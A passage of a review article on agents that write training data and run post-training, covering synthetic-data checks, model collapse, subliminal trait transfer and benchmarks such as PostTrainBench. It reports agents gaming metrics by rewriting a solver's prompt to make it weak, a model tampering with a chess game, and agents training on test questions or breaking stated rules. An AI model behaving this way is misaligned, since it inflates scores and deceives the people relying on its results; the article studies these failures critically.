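After training, the small model outperformed the strong solver that had helped select its questions. This could still be distillation, because the strong solver had no legal training of this kind, and Kimi-K2.6 wrote the questions and supplied the rewards. Testing whether such data can advance the frontier would require training a model at least as capable as Kimi-K2.6.

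The search was not entirely separate from the benchmark, because the judge that accepted questions had access to statistics on how the solvers performed on PRBench. The agent's questions were also much shorter than the plain ones and happened to be closer in length to PRBench's, which may explain part of the lead.

### Optimising the agent's instructions

Kulikov and colleagues used a second loop to improve the agent by rewriting its instructions. A model looked for common problems in records of failed attempts, then had a coding agent revise the instructions. The system kept the new version only if more of the questions it wrote from a set of validation papers separated the two solvers. Over 233 iterations, the share of questions that passed rose from 62.1% to 79.6%.

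Some changes were repairs, such as a strict format for rubrics that stopped the scoring software from failing. Another change removed negative marks, which had often penalised good answers by mistake. The most important change was an instruction to the challenger to treat a question as too easy if someone could answer it without reading the paper.

The 79.6% is the share of questions that passed the filter, not a trained model's score. It was also measured on the same validation papers the system used to decide which versions to keep. A higher pass rate means less wasted computing, but not necessarily better training data. For example, a question about an obscure number in one paper separates the solvers well but teaches almost nothing general. Kulikov and colleagues found such questions in their computer science data, and an instruction to test paper-specific knowledge could encourage more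 of them.

The agents also met the target without improving the questions. In some runs, an agent changed the weak solver's prompt to tell it to be weak, which widened the gap. Kulikov and colleagues responded by restricting what the agents could do.

### One model as author, judge and grader

In the computer science experiment, Kimi-K2.6 wrote the questions, reference answers and rubrics, judged the solvers, supplied the reward during training and graded the final test. If it gets the result of a paper's experiment wrong, it will write the error into the rubric and reward the small model for repeating it. The test score will then rise as the small model learns the error.

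Both training sets share this problem, so it can't by itself explain why one beat the other. However, Kimi-K2.6's judgements shaped the agent's questions much more often, so those questions may have taught its preferences more thoroughly. The legal results are reassuring because the agent's data led by 0.050 when Kimi-K2.6 graded the answers and by 0.064 when GPT-5 did, on rubrics that neither model had written. The computer science scores were not checked this way.

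*VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes tasks for professions such as finance and law, where no program can test the answer. The system is designed to catch mistakes made in writing the tasks. One agent builds an analysis from quoted passages of public documents, and code checks every quotation and calculation. A second agent draws its own conclusions from the same passages without seeing the first agent's. A third compares the two analyses and traces each difference to its cause. The system writes the question only after the analysis has passed these checks.

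Two reviewers with finance backgrounds examined 186 of the tasks and found that 93.5% needed no substantive revision. Nine of the other 12 had unfair scoring, such as rejecting a reasonable alternative answer. Writing the question last also seems to help. When the agents wrote 20 questions and then looked for answers, 15 appeared to pass verification, but five of those had needed corrections to their details along the way. When the agents found the answers first, only one of the 20 questions needed such a correction.

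The second agent is not fully independent, because GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the work at every stage. Two copies of a model can misread the same passage in the same way, so the third agent also goes back to the documents to check assumptions the two analyses share. In finance, the independent derivation exposed faults in 5.9% of candidate tasks. A later review compared each question with its scoring rules and sent back 47% of tasks at first reading. Most repairs therefore addressed unclear or unfair questions rather than wrong answers.

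Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B on verified solutions to 400 finance tasks. Its pass rate rose from 6.7% (five tasks) to 21.3% (16 tasks) on 75 held-out tasks, and from 29.6% to 51.9% on an outside finance benchmark. These gains show that the data is useful, but they are measured against the model before this training, not against one trained on the same amount of expert-written data. The checking also takes a lot of computation. A typical task used 24.4 million tokens, as much text as a few hundred novels.

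### Writing tasks to order

AutoDataBench measures how well an agent writes a single training task when it must choose its own method. It is unrelated to Weco's AutoData or Meta's Autodata. Luo and colleagues took 24 tasks from three public benchmarks covering terminal and software work, scientific computing, and business workflows. The model to be improved, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempted each task six times. The author agent reads those attempts and has 45 minutes to write a new task that tests the same weaknesses, along with the task's working environment and automatic checker.

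The score for each task is

score = gate × difficulty × quality

The gate is 0 if the task has a disqualifying defect, such as a leaked answer or a checker that accepts wrong results, and 1 otherwise. Difficulty is 1 if DeepSeek-V4-Pro solves the new task in one to four of six attempts, and 0 otherwise. Quality is based on a hidden list of behaviours drawn from the original attempts, such as settling a conflict between two documents by their dates without checking which one replaces the other. A task that brings out 60% of the listed behaviours gets full marks, because a new task could hardly bring out all of them without copying the old one.

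| Author agent | Right difficulty | Of those, free of defects | Score | Cost per usable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 21.3% | 90.0% | 0.184 | $11.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.3% | 100.0% | 0.177 | $27.69 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 14.6% | 100.0% | 0.139 | $10.49 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.7% | 90.0% | 0.130 | $18.69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25.0% | 41.7% | 0.097 | $4.81 |

The agents understood what the new task should exercise. Among usable tasks, quality averaged between 0.70 and 0.97. As in Meta's experiments, the obstacle was difficulty, and at least three-quarters of the tasks fell outside the target range. According to Luo and colleagues, a task that keeps the decision the target model got wrong tends to be too hard for every solver. Restating the original with new names and numbers is easier, but the gate rejects such tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the only agent writing tasks for itself, hit the right difficulty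 most often but scored lowest because more than half of those tasks had defects.

Six attempts measure difficulty only roughly. A task that the target model solves 80% of the time would still land in the accepted range about a third of the time:

1 − P(0) − P(5) − P(6) = 1 − 0.000 − 0.393 − 0.262 ≈ 0.34

Kimi-K3's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 when it had 180 minutes instead of 45, which gave it time to run the target model on its drafts and adjust them. It produced about three times as many usable tasks for about three times the money, so the cost per usable task rose only slightly, from $11.88 to $12.62. At the 45-minute rate, 10,000 usable tasks would cost about $119,000 and take 41,000 hours of agent time. A laboratory running 1,000 sessions at once could finish them in about two days. This estimate excludes the cost of running the target model and the judge.

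The low scores therefore reflect a tight time limit as much as a lack of ability. Luo and colleagues never trained a model on the tasks, so nobody knows whether training on a task with a score of 1 fixes the weakness it was written for. Claude Opus 5 wrote the hidden lists and judged the results, and no Claude model was among the agents that wrote the tasks. The rankings also changed completely from one benchmark to another, and eight tasks from each is too few to say which agent is best at what.

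### Model collapse

A more general objection is that models trained on model-written data will deteriorate. A model never reproduces its training data perfectly. If each new model is trained on the previous one's output, the errors can build up until the output no longer resembles the original data, a problem researchers call model collapse.

The simplest example uses a bell curve. Suppose the real data has variance σ². We draw n samples, fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, throw the real data away, and draw the next samples from the fitted curve. The estimated variance is

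σ̂² = (1/n) Σ (x_i − x̄)²

On average this is slightly too small, because the samples lie closer to their own mean x̄ than to the true mean:

E[σ̂²] = (1 − 1/n) σ²

With 100 samples, the expected variance shrinks by 1% per generation. After 100 generations, it is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37% of the original. This average includes some lucky runs in which the variance grew, and in a typical run only about 13% is left. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) has a proof that the variance eventually goes to zero.

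Larger samples greatly reduce the loss of variance. With a million samples per generation, the expected variance would fall by only 0.01% over 100 generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) examines what happens when the sample grows over time. In the bell-curve example, if the sample starts at 100 and doubles each generation, the total expected loss over all generations is only about 2%.

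Language models train on trillions of tokens, but a rare fact may appear in only a handful of documents. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a certain error code. A sample of 10,000 documents will leave it out with probability

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

and a model that learns only from that sample has no way to recover it. This is how collapse usually begins. *Context Collapse* (2026) distinguishes an early stage, in which models lose rare material, from a late one in which all their output becomes narrow. In the most extreme case, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total collapse, the model gives all its probability to a single token.

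### Keeping real data and checking synthetic data

The example depends on throwing the real data away, which developers have no reason to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares replacing the data in each generation with adding to it. The mathematics is for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship. If c is the error of the first model, trained on real data, then after n generations the two approaches give

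- replacing: error = c × n
- accumulating: error ≤ c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the pool. The tenth generation's batch is a tenth of the data, so its mistakes move the fit by about a tenth as much and add about a hundredth as much squared error. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result to other statistical models.

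Even when the error stops growing, the limit of 1.64 allows a model to have up to 64% more error than the first one. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. But developers usually generate examples because real ones don't exist, so the fair comparison is often with a model trained on no examples of that kind.

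*Context Collapse* describes a more serious theoretical result called "strong model collapse", in which even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as the dataset grows. The 57 billion synthetic tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining are about 1% of its training text, ten times that share. The theorem concerns what happens as the amount of data keeps increasing, so this doesn't refute it. But the theory treats synthetic text as a flawed copy of the real distribution, while midtraining data is deliberately unlike the average web page in order to teach skills that the web covers poorly.

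Most of the mathematics also assumes that nobody checks the synthetic data. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses a regression model that retrains only on examples accepted by a verifier. Retraining can then improve the model, depending on the verifier's bias, its selectivity and the number of examples it accepts. A verifier helps by adding information that the generating model lacked. A program's tests do this when they reject a repair that the model had judged correct. A judge that misses the same errors as the generating model adds much less information.

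Checking examples one at a time doesn't ensure that a dataset is varied. An agent could write 10,000 correct problems about compound interest, and every one would pass. Meta's Autodata evaluates individual examples, and Kulikov and colleagues leave measures of diversity across the whole dataset to future work. Current practice keeps real data and checks much of what models write, so dramatic model collapse is a weak objection to it. The gradual loss of rare knowledge is a stronger objection, because neither correctness checks nor average benchmark scores would reveal it.

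### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Synthetic data can also carry traits that no reader would find in it. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first described, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model by training on data unrelated to that trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the standard subliminal learning experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes any reply that contains anything but numbers. They then train a student, which starts as a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training.

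One explanation relies on the shared starting point. Let δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the outputs on number prompts respond to small changes in parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. One training step of size η that brings the student's outputs closer moves its parameters by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

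δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

so imitating the teacher on numbers moves the student at least slightly towards the teacher in general. As *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes, the theory strictly covers only a single step from the shared starting point, while real training takes thousands.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They trained with LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The transfer was strongest when the correction was medium-sized and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the instructions at the top of the conversation. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same default instructions as its training, compared with 8.9% for the original model. With different instructions, the student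 named them in 19.9%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports the effect only under LoRA-style training, and traces it to a single direction that the student learns to add to its internal activity.

Later experiments have loosened these conditions. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open research models whose developers released versions with different starting parameters and training data. The researchers counted how often a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did, and measured by how much.

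| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect therefore does not require a shared starting point, but it is much weaker without one. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all the parameters of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, which contradicts the claim that transfer is purely a product of LoRA. Nief and colleagues instead used chat models with 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, so the conditions may differ between the two studies.

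Part of the signal came from how often each number appeared in the teacher's replies. Tang and colleagues made new sequences by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. These sequences produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in the Pythia models and 5% to 36% in the OLMo models.

A student model can also pick up skills and harmful behaviour from a teacher's unrelated outputs, not only harmless traits such as a fondness for cats. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in phrases, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another student, trained only on numbers, learned to answer some prompts in French if they contained a woman's name. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game by tampering with it. A student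 trained on that teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

The strength of the transfer depended on the set-up. The chess student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain more information than the text alone. Another student, trained to learn an arbitrary mathematical function through unrelated text, made real progress with those probabilities and none without them. In all of these experiments, the teacher and student came from the same base model.

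When a laboratory uses its current model to write training examples for a next version built on the same base, the conditions are close to those in which traits transfer most strongly between models. Meta's experiments were further from those conditions because Kimi-K2.6 wrote questions for a Qwen model, which learned from rewards on its own answers instead of imitating text. Using different base models does not fully prevent transfer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between such models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects.

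*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering the data by meaning may not stop the transfer. Someone who read all 100,000 number sequences from the chess experiment would find nothing about chess. A developer would have to test the trained model for the behaviour, which requires knowing what to look for, or examine the teacher before it writes any data.

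## Whether agents learn from the results of training

A good researcher uses the result of each training run to plan the next dataset. If agents that choose or write training examples can do the same, they should need fewer runs to produce a good dataset.

### Running, searching and learning

An agent runs the loop if it prepares a dataset, trains a model on it, tests the model and starts again without help. It searches if it tries many datasets and keeps the best one. It learns if it uses each result to make the next dataset better than it would have been without that result.

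Searching and learning are hard to tell apart on the usual graph, which shows the best score so far. That line never falls, even if the agent learns nothing. Suppose an agent makes n datasets without looking at a single score. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that some later attempt beats the first is

1 − 1/n

or 90% for ten attempts.

Researchers could separate the two abilities by giving the same agent the same number of training runs under two conditions. In one, it sees each score before making the next dataset, and in the other it sees no scores. An agent that learns should end up with a better dataset when it sees the scores, and its fifth attempts should be better on average than its first. A third condition, in which the agent sees scores from other datasets, would rule out the possibility that it improves only because it has spent longer on the problem. Each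 condition would need many runs, because scores vary by chance. None of the studies below did all of this, but one came fairly close.

### Four agents and six benchmarks

*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents the same model to improve, a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 that had only been pretrained. For each of six benchmarks, an agent had 16 hours and $500 worth of training. It could create any examples and adjust a short list of training settings, but it could not change the training program or the test. Claude Opus 4.8 supplied the reasoning and worked solutions for every agent, so part of any gain is distillation.

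| Benchmark | Untrained | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 12.0% | 46.0% | 35.0% | 33.0% | 42.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7.0% | 5.0% | 22.0% | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder repairs) | 0.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 61.0% | 56.0% | 52.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% |
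| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 30.0% | 40.8% | 49.2% | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 1.1% | 10.1% | 5.6% | 20.2% | 12.4% |

These agents can run the loop. In 20 of the 24 searches, the chosen model beat the untrained one, sometimes by a wide margin. A different agent did best on each of the three software benchmarks.

The scores are weaker evidence than they look, because each agent chose its model using the same questions that produced the final score, and each agent had only one run on each benchmark. The scores are also quite noisy. The model Claude Sonnet 5 chose scored 64% on GPQA during the search and 52% on the same 100 questions afterwards. That 12-point drop is larger than most of the gains on that benchmark.

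Meng, Du and colleagues report that agents improved on their first valid attempt in 14 of the 24 searches (58.33%), which they treat as a sign that agents can refine a data strategy from feedback. But the median search had between four and five valid attempts. If attempts came in random order, a later one would beat the first in 75% to 80% of searches of that length. Some searches had only two attempts, which lowers the expected share across all 24, but given the median, that share can't fall below about two-thirds. The agents therefore did no better than they would have by ignoring their scores. Ties may explain some of the shortfall, and agents may try their best idea first.

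The other headline figure makes the agents look worse than they are. Of the 23 searches that continued after reaching their best score, 18 (78.26%) ended with a lower score and five ended with a tie. None could have ended higher, because the higher score would then have been its best. Agents also chose when to stop, and the median search used 6.55 of its 16 hours. An agent that continues after a success and stops after a few disappointing results will nearly always finish below its best score, whether or not it learns.

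Individual searches are more informative. On AIME, Claude Sonnet 5's first eight valid attempts scored no higher than 15%, half the untrained model's score. The ninth scored 55.0% and the tenth 55.8%, and later attempts stayed between 47.5% and 55.8%. If the ninth score had been luck, the next ones would have dropped back. The agent evidently recognised a good recipe and stuck to it, although this doesn't show that the eight failures helped it find the recipe.

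### What the stronger runs had in common

Meng, Du and colleagues read the records and named four traits of stronger runs. In these runs, the agent correctly worked out what the model was failing at, and it checked examples by running code or comparing several answers instead of trusting its own opinion. It also trained the model on the behaviour that the test rewards, and kept its best model when later attempts did worse.

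The most striking example of the third trait comes from SWE-bench Verified, where a model trained only on the final action of each repair scored 39%. Models trained on two variants of the dataset, one of which trained on every turn, scored 8% and 9%. The training settings also changed, so the choice of turns may not account for the whole difference. The traits come from comparing finished runs, and nobody has tested them one at a time.

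More reasoning also seemed to help. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 52% on SWE-bench Verified at its maximum effort, compared with 35% at a lower setting, in one run at each. On the first attempt, before the agent had any results to learn from, the scores were 36% and 25%, so at least part of the gain came from better planning. The maximum-effort run also spent more than twice as much on training.

### Seven attempts that did not help

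In a separate experiment, Kimi K2.6 tried to improve another copy of itself on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. This copy had already been through post-training and solved 33% of the tasks. The search took 12.3 hours and cost about $739.

| Attempt | Training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 successful repairs from SWE-smith | Stopped before testing |
| 2 | The same repairs, with much less training | 8% |
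| 3 | 300 short repairs based on SWE-Gym's reference fixes | 10% |
| 4 | Longer versions with more steps, and gentler training | 21% |
| 5 | Ten of the untrained copy's own successes | 16% |
| 6 | One example of 39 tokens, with almost no training | 22% |
| 7 | 300 SWE-Gym repairs in a new format | 21% |

The agent did learn something here. After the second attempt, it inspected the data and found that its conversion program had dropped the results of every tool call from the examples. Fixing this and lengthening the examples raised the score from 8% to 21%.

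The sixth attempt was a sensible control, because a barely changed model should score about the same as before. It scored 22% instead of 33%. A gap of 11 tasks in 100 could be chance, but something in the way the system ran trained models could also have been lowering every score. The agent changed the format of the tool calls once more, got 21%, and submitted the barely trained model. Meng, Du and colleagues suggest that the target was already too capable for this agent to improve. But the sixth result suggests that the data may not have been at fault, and an experienced researcher would probably have retested the untrained model under the same conditions before building another dataset.

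### A system that separates the search from the test

*Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter design. Its system divides the research among several roles, and GPT-5.6 Sol fills most of them.

| Role | Job |
|---|---|
| Coordinator | Picks the next direction from earlier findings and states what result would count against it |
| Builder | Writes the code that carries out the plan |
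| Analyzer | Interprets the results without seeing the plan or its hypothesis |
| Plan Summarizer | Compares that interpretation with the hypothesis and records the findings |
| Run Summarizer | Adds the findings to a memory that every coordinator reads |

The Analyzer isn't shown the hypothesis, so it can't interpret the results to fit it. This addresses a fault of the agents on Curation-Bench, which wrote a theory to explain every rise and fall in the results. Ordinary software controls what each role sees and runs every experiment with the same model, training budget and test.

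The agents receive only in-loop scores, such as results on AIME 2024 when they choose mathematics examples. The system picks the winner by those results and only then tests it on AIME 2025 and three other sets of problems.

Ding and colleagues gave agents four tasks. In the first two, agents chose 384 of 3,840 worked solutions for training a 7-billion-parameter model in mathematics or coding, and the baseline was a random selection. In the other two, they worked on reinforcement learning for a 0.5-billion-parameter model. One of these tasks was to design the reward, with a reward for correct answers only as the baseline, and the other was to decide the order of the problems, with a random order as the baseline. Each coordinator could test five plans.

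The table gives held-out averages over four benchmarks per task. The first number in each cell is the percentage of problems the model solved at least once in several tries, and the second is the percentage of all its answers that were correct.

| Task | Baseline | One coordinator | Three coordinators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing mathematics examples | 59.7 / 43.6 | 65.6 / 45.3 | 63.7 / 44.9 |
| Choosing coding examples | 32.4 / 24.8 | 33.5 / 25.4 | 35.1 / 27.2 |
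| Designing the reward | 12.5 / 7.6 | 14.9 / 7.8 | 15.5 / 7.2 |
| Ordering the problems | 12.5 / 7.6 | 14.0 / 7.8 | 14.4 / 7.9 |

The agents beat the baseline on the first measure in every task. On the second measure, the largest gain was 2.4 points, and the reward designed with three coordinators did slightly worse than the baseline. Training on the agents' choices mostly improved the models' chance of solving a problem eventually, without making a typical answer much more reliable.

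The largest single gain is on AIME 2025, where the score rose 13.34 points, from 33.33% to 46.67%. The exam has only 30 problems, so the model solved 14 instead of 10, counting a problem as solved if the model got it right at least once in 32 tries. Those four problems and two more on another competition account for five of the 5.85 points by which the mathematics average rose. The table shows the best of three runs, chosen by in-loop score. The average over the three runs with one coordinator was 40% on AIME 2025, a gain of two problems.

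### Evidence that results improved later attempts

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Ding and colleagues compared it with four alternatives on the mathematics task. In the first, one agent did all the work in a single session. The second had no memory of earlier findings, so it developed each strategy independently. The third received only scores, and the fourth received scores and the raw records of each experiment, but no analysis of them.

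The version without memory is close to an agent that never sees its scores. The full system beat it, and beat the best of the four alternatives by 6.67 points in-loop and 2.62 points on the held-out average. This is the most direct evidence that agents can learn from training results, but it is thin. The in-loop lead is two problems out of 30 on a single task, and the full system's figures come from the best of its three runs.

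A coding search that Ding and colleagues describe in detail adds to the evidence, because it gives the score of every attempt. Three coordinators proposed 15 plans between them. The averages, in the order of the proposals, were:

- plans 1 to 5: 42.9%
- plans 6 to 10: 45.7%
- plans 11 to 15: 45.0%

The average score rose by more than two points, which is large compared with the variation within each group. If the agents had only been searching, the best score would have risen but the average would have stayed the same. The average then levelled off, and none of the last six plans beat the ninth.

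The ninth plan drew on three earlier findings. The results of one plan had suggested that repetitive reasoning did harm. Another plan had shortened the examples, which didn't help. A third had relied on a language model's judgements of quality, which proved uninformative. The ninth therefore replaced highly repetitive examples with less repetitive ones of the same kind and length, and used a fixed rule to measure repetition. It scored 48.1%, against 44.9% for the plan it was based on. An agent that ignored its results would be unlikely to arrive at such a specific combination. However, this search was the best of three, and these are all in-loop scores.

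### When higher in-loop scores stop helping

A search that goes on improving its in-loop score while held-out performance stalls or falls is overfitting. Part of this is luck. Suppose that datasets really differ in quality with variance σ_q², and that the in-loop test adds noise with variance σ_e². If both follow bell curves, the expected true quality of a dataset that scored s is

μ + (s − μ) × σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

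where μ is the average. If quality has a standard deviation of 2 points and the noise one of 4, the fraction is 4/20. A dataset that scores 10 points above average is then only about 2 points better than average. Agents can also overfit without any luck, by studying the questions that the model got wrong and making data that suits those questions and few others.

The mathematics searches with three coordinators may show this happening. Late in the search, the average in-loop score rose from 47.78% to 54.44%. The average held-out score on AIME 2025 fell from a peak of 46.67% to 41.11%, which was still above the baseline. Ding and colleagues consider this consistent with overfitting. Their caution is appropriate because, over the three runs together, the in-loop gain was six problems and the held-out loss was five.

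A larger in-loop test would reduce the noise, and repeated training runs would reduce it further, but both use more compute, which offsets some of what the agent saves. Stopping when the held-out score peaks does not solve the problem, because using held-out scores to decide when to stop makes them part of the search.

### Control of the whole post-training process

In the studies so far, people had fixed most of the training process. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, leave all of it to the agent. The agent gets a small pretrained model with at most 4 billion parameters, one chip, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on a given benchmark. It has to find or write the data, choose the training method and write the code. There are four models and seven benchmarks. The overall score is a weighted average in which each benchmark's weight is proportional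 to

1 / (official score − untrained score)

The official score is the score of the version that the model's own developer post-trained. A point in competition mathematics therefore counts about three times as much as a point in function calling, which requires the model to call a software tool in exactly the right format.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent in March 2026, with a score of 23.2. *TrainExplorer* (2026), which describes a scaffold for this task, includes scores for newer models.

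| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained models | 7.5 |
| Untrained models with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | 31.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 36.2 |
| GLM-5.2 in TrainExplorer | 39.0 |
| Official post-trained versions | 51.1 |

In the second row, the untrained models more than double their score when the prompt shows them how to answer, so some of the gain from training may also come from learning how to answer. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. The best agents now score higher than that, so formatting alone probably no longer explains their scores.

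Agents do best on narrow skills. The models that GPT-5.6 Sol trained averaged 94.4% in function calling, compared with 85.0% for the official versions. In competition mathematics, they averaged 7.5%, compared with 29.2%. An agent's model has to do well on only one test. Beating the official version on that test is much easier than replacing it, because the official version also has to handle every other kind of request.

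In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents written procedures for planning, preparing data, training, testing and keeping records. The procedures raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.2 to 26.9 and raised the score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker model, from 12.1 to 19.6. The GPT-5.4 gain is hard to interpret because Rank and colleagues measured that model without the procedures at 20.2, three points below Yu and colleagues' baseline.

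The procedures mainly helped agents run the loop of training and testing. In the part of the study that counted individual attempts, GPT-5.4 with the full set of procedures trained and tested a model 111 times and kept seven improvements (6.3%). Without the procedures, it made 86 attempts and kept five (5.8%). Each attempt was about as likely to succeed with the procedures as without them. Using data that resembled the benchmark and changing the format of prompts and answers helped most often.

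### Contamination and other invalid gains

An agent with full control can also raise its score without improving the model. Rank and colleagues had a language model examine the code and data from each run, and in the later part of their study it flagged 23 cases of contamination. Some agents put test questions directly into the training data. Others wrote training examples based on test questions the model had failed, or used public datasets that contained material from the test. Agents also broke other rules, for example by submitting a model they had not trained or using an outside model without permission. Any flagged run received the untrained model's score, so the cases the checker caught do not inflate the results. The checker may have missed other cases, and some of its flags may have been wrong.

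Some of the contamination was probably accidental. The test questions for function calling are available online under the label "train", and one agent repeatedly took them for training data. Other cases were harder to excuse, because the agents had acknowledged the rule earlier in the session. One of them forgot a restriction after hours of failed attempts, probably because the instruction no longer fitted in its context window.

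Stronger models don't necessarily have less of this problem. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the original study and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Opus 4.6 for the experiments in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* because three newer Claude models gave erratic results or trained on test material.

Invalid gains are especially damaging in a loop, because if contamination raises a score, the agent will conclude that the contaminated dataset was good and build the next one on it. Telling agents the rules helps, but it is safer to keep the test questions out of their reach, as Ding and colleagues did with the held-out problems.

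### Whether better scaffolds and memory will close the gap

The agents may lack the right tools to learn from experiments. People keep notebooks, read papers and ask colleagues for advice, and an agent with a good memory and scaffold might learn as they do. Lim and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 a journal of its experiments, a library of training techniques and a second agent that diagnosed each model. On three of PostTrainBench's benchmarks, Claude then closed 75.1% of the gap to the official model, up from 48.6%.

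Yet the agent accepted none of the second agent's 21 suggestions about changing its approach, though it accepted all 22 about details such as output format. On one benchmark, it noted in its journal that imitation training had stopped helping, and it wrote a program for reinforcement learning but never ran it. Agents also rarely changed their approach in 1,338 earlier PostTrainBench runs, doing so in only 74 of 3,557 steps from one training run to the next (2.1%). Lim and colleagues count only changes of training method, type of data source or sequence of training stages. That definition would exclude the ninth plan in the coding search, so the 2.1% doesn't mean that agents learn nothing about data.

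Agents can use a different approach once someone decides on it. Partway through some runs, a person told the agent to switch, while a copy of the same run continued on its own with the same remaining time. The redirected run did better on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points. This suggests that the agent could change course but did not choose to, and a longer memory does not solve that.

A scaffold can get agents to try more approaches by requiring it, as compulsory adaptation did on Curation-Bench. *TrainExplorer* first lists possible strategies from more than 300 papers, then changes one component at a time so that the agents can see what each change did. Its agents changed their training objective or data source in 37.5% of steps, compared with 9.5% for the same language model in Claude Code, and the overall score rose from 31.7 to 39.0. In tests on one small model, removing the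 list lowered the score by 5.3 points, and removing the rule about single changes lowered it by 3.6.

About 3.3 of the 7.3 points of improvement come from function calling, where the average score rose from 47.9% to 92.0%. Scores on that benchmark vary widely between agents, so the scaffold may have helped there mostly by preventing failed runs. The agents choose their final model by its score during the search, and *TrainExplorer* has no separate held-out test to show how much of the gain would carry over to new data.

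The reply is therefore partly right. Scaffolds already make agents much better at running the loop, and the best ones get agents to explore more widely. But people supplied the procedures and selected the papers, and a new field might have few papers. Better models may reduce the need for such help, since scores in the standard scaffolds rose from 23.2 to 36.2 between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) proposes another way to reduce it, by collecting records of agents doing post-training and training the skill into the model itself.

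## How much of algorithmic progress comes from better data

AI agents can already build datasets that improve models on particular tests. How much this could speed up AI development depends on how much algorithmic progress comes from better data. Developers now need far less compute to reach a given level of ability than they did ten years ago, but estimates of how much of that reduction came from data vary widely.

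### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers measure an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to achieve the same result without it. In an example from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a model needs three times as much compute with an old algorithm as with a new one to reach the same prediction error, so the new algorithm has a gain of 3. The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication.

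The gain can differ from one budget to another, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write it as a function f(C). Training with the new method on

C / f(C)

A change to the training method has a gain of f if training with the new method on C/f FLOP gives the same performance as training with the old method on C FLOP. The change is scale-independent if f is constant, so that a gain of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP is still 2 at 10²⁵ FLOP, and scale-dependent if f grows or shrinks with C.

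Better datasets can also produce compute-equivalent gains. Switching nanochat to the ClimbMix dataset produced a gain of about 1.37. But most estimates of algorithmic progress compare models from different years, which differ in both methods and data, so they combine the gains from the two.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. They then assume that

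capability = k × log(compute) + b

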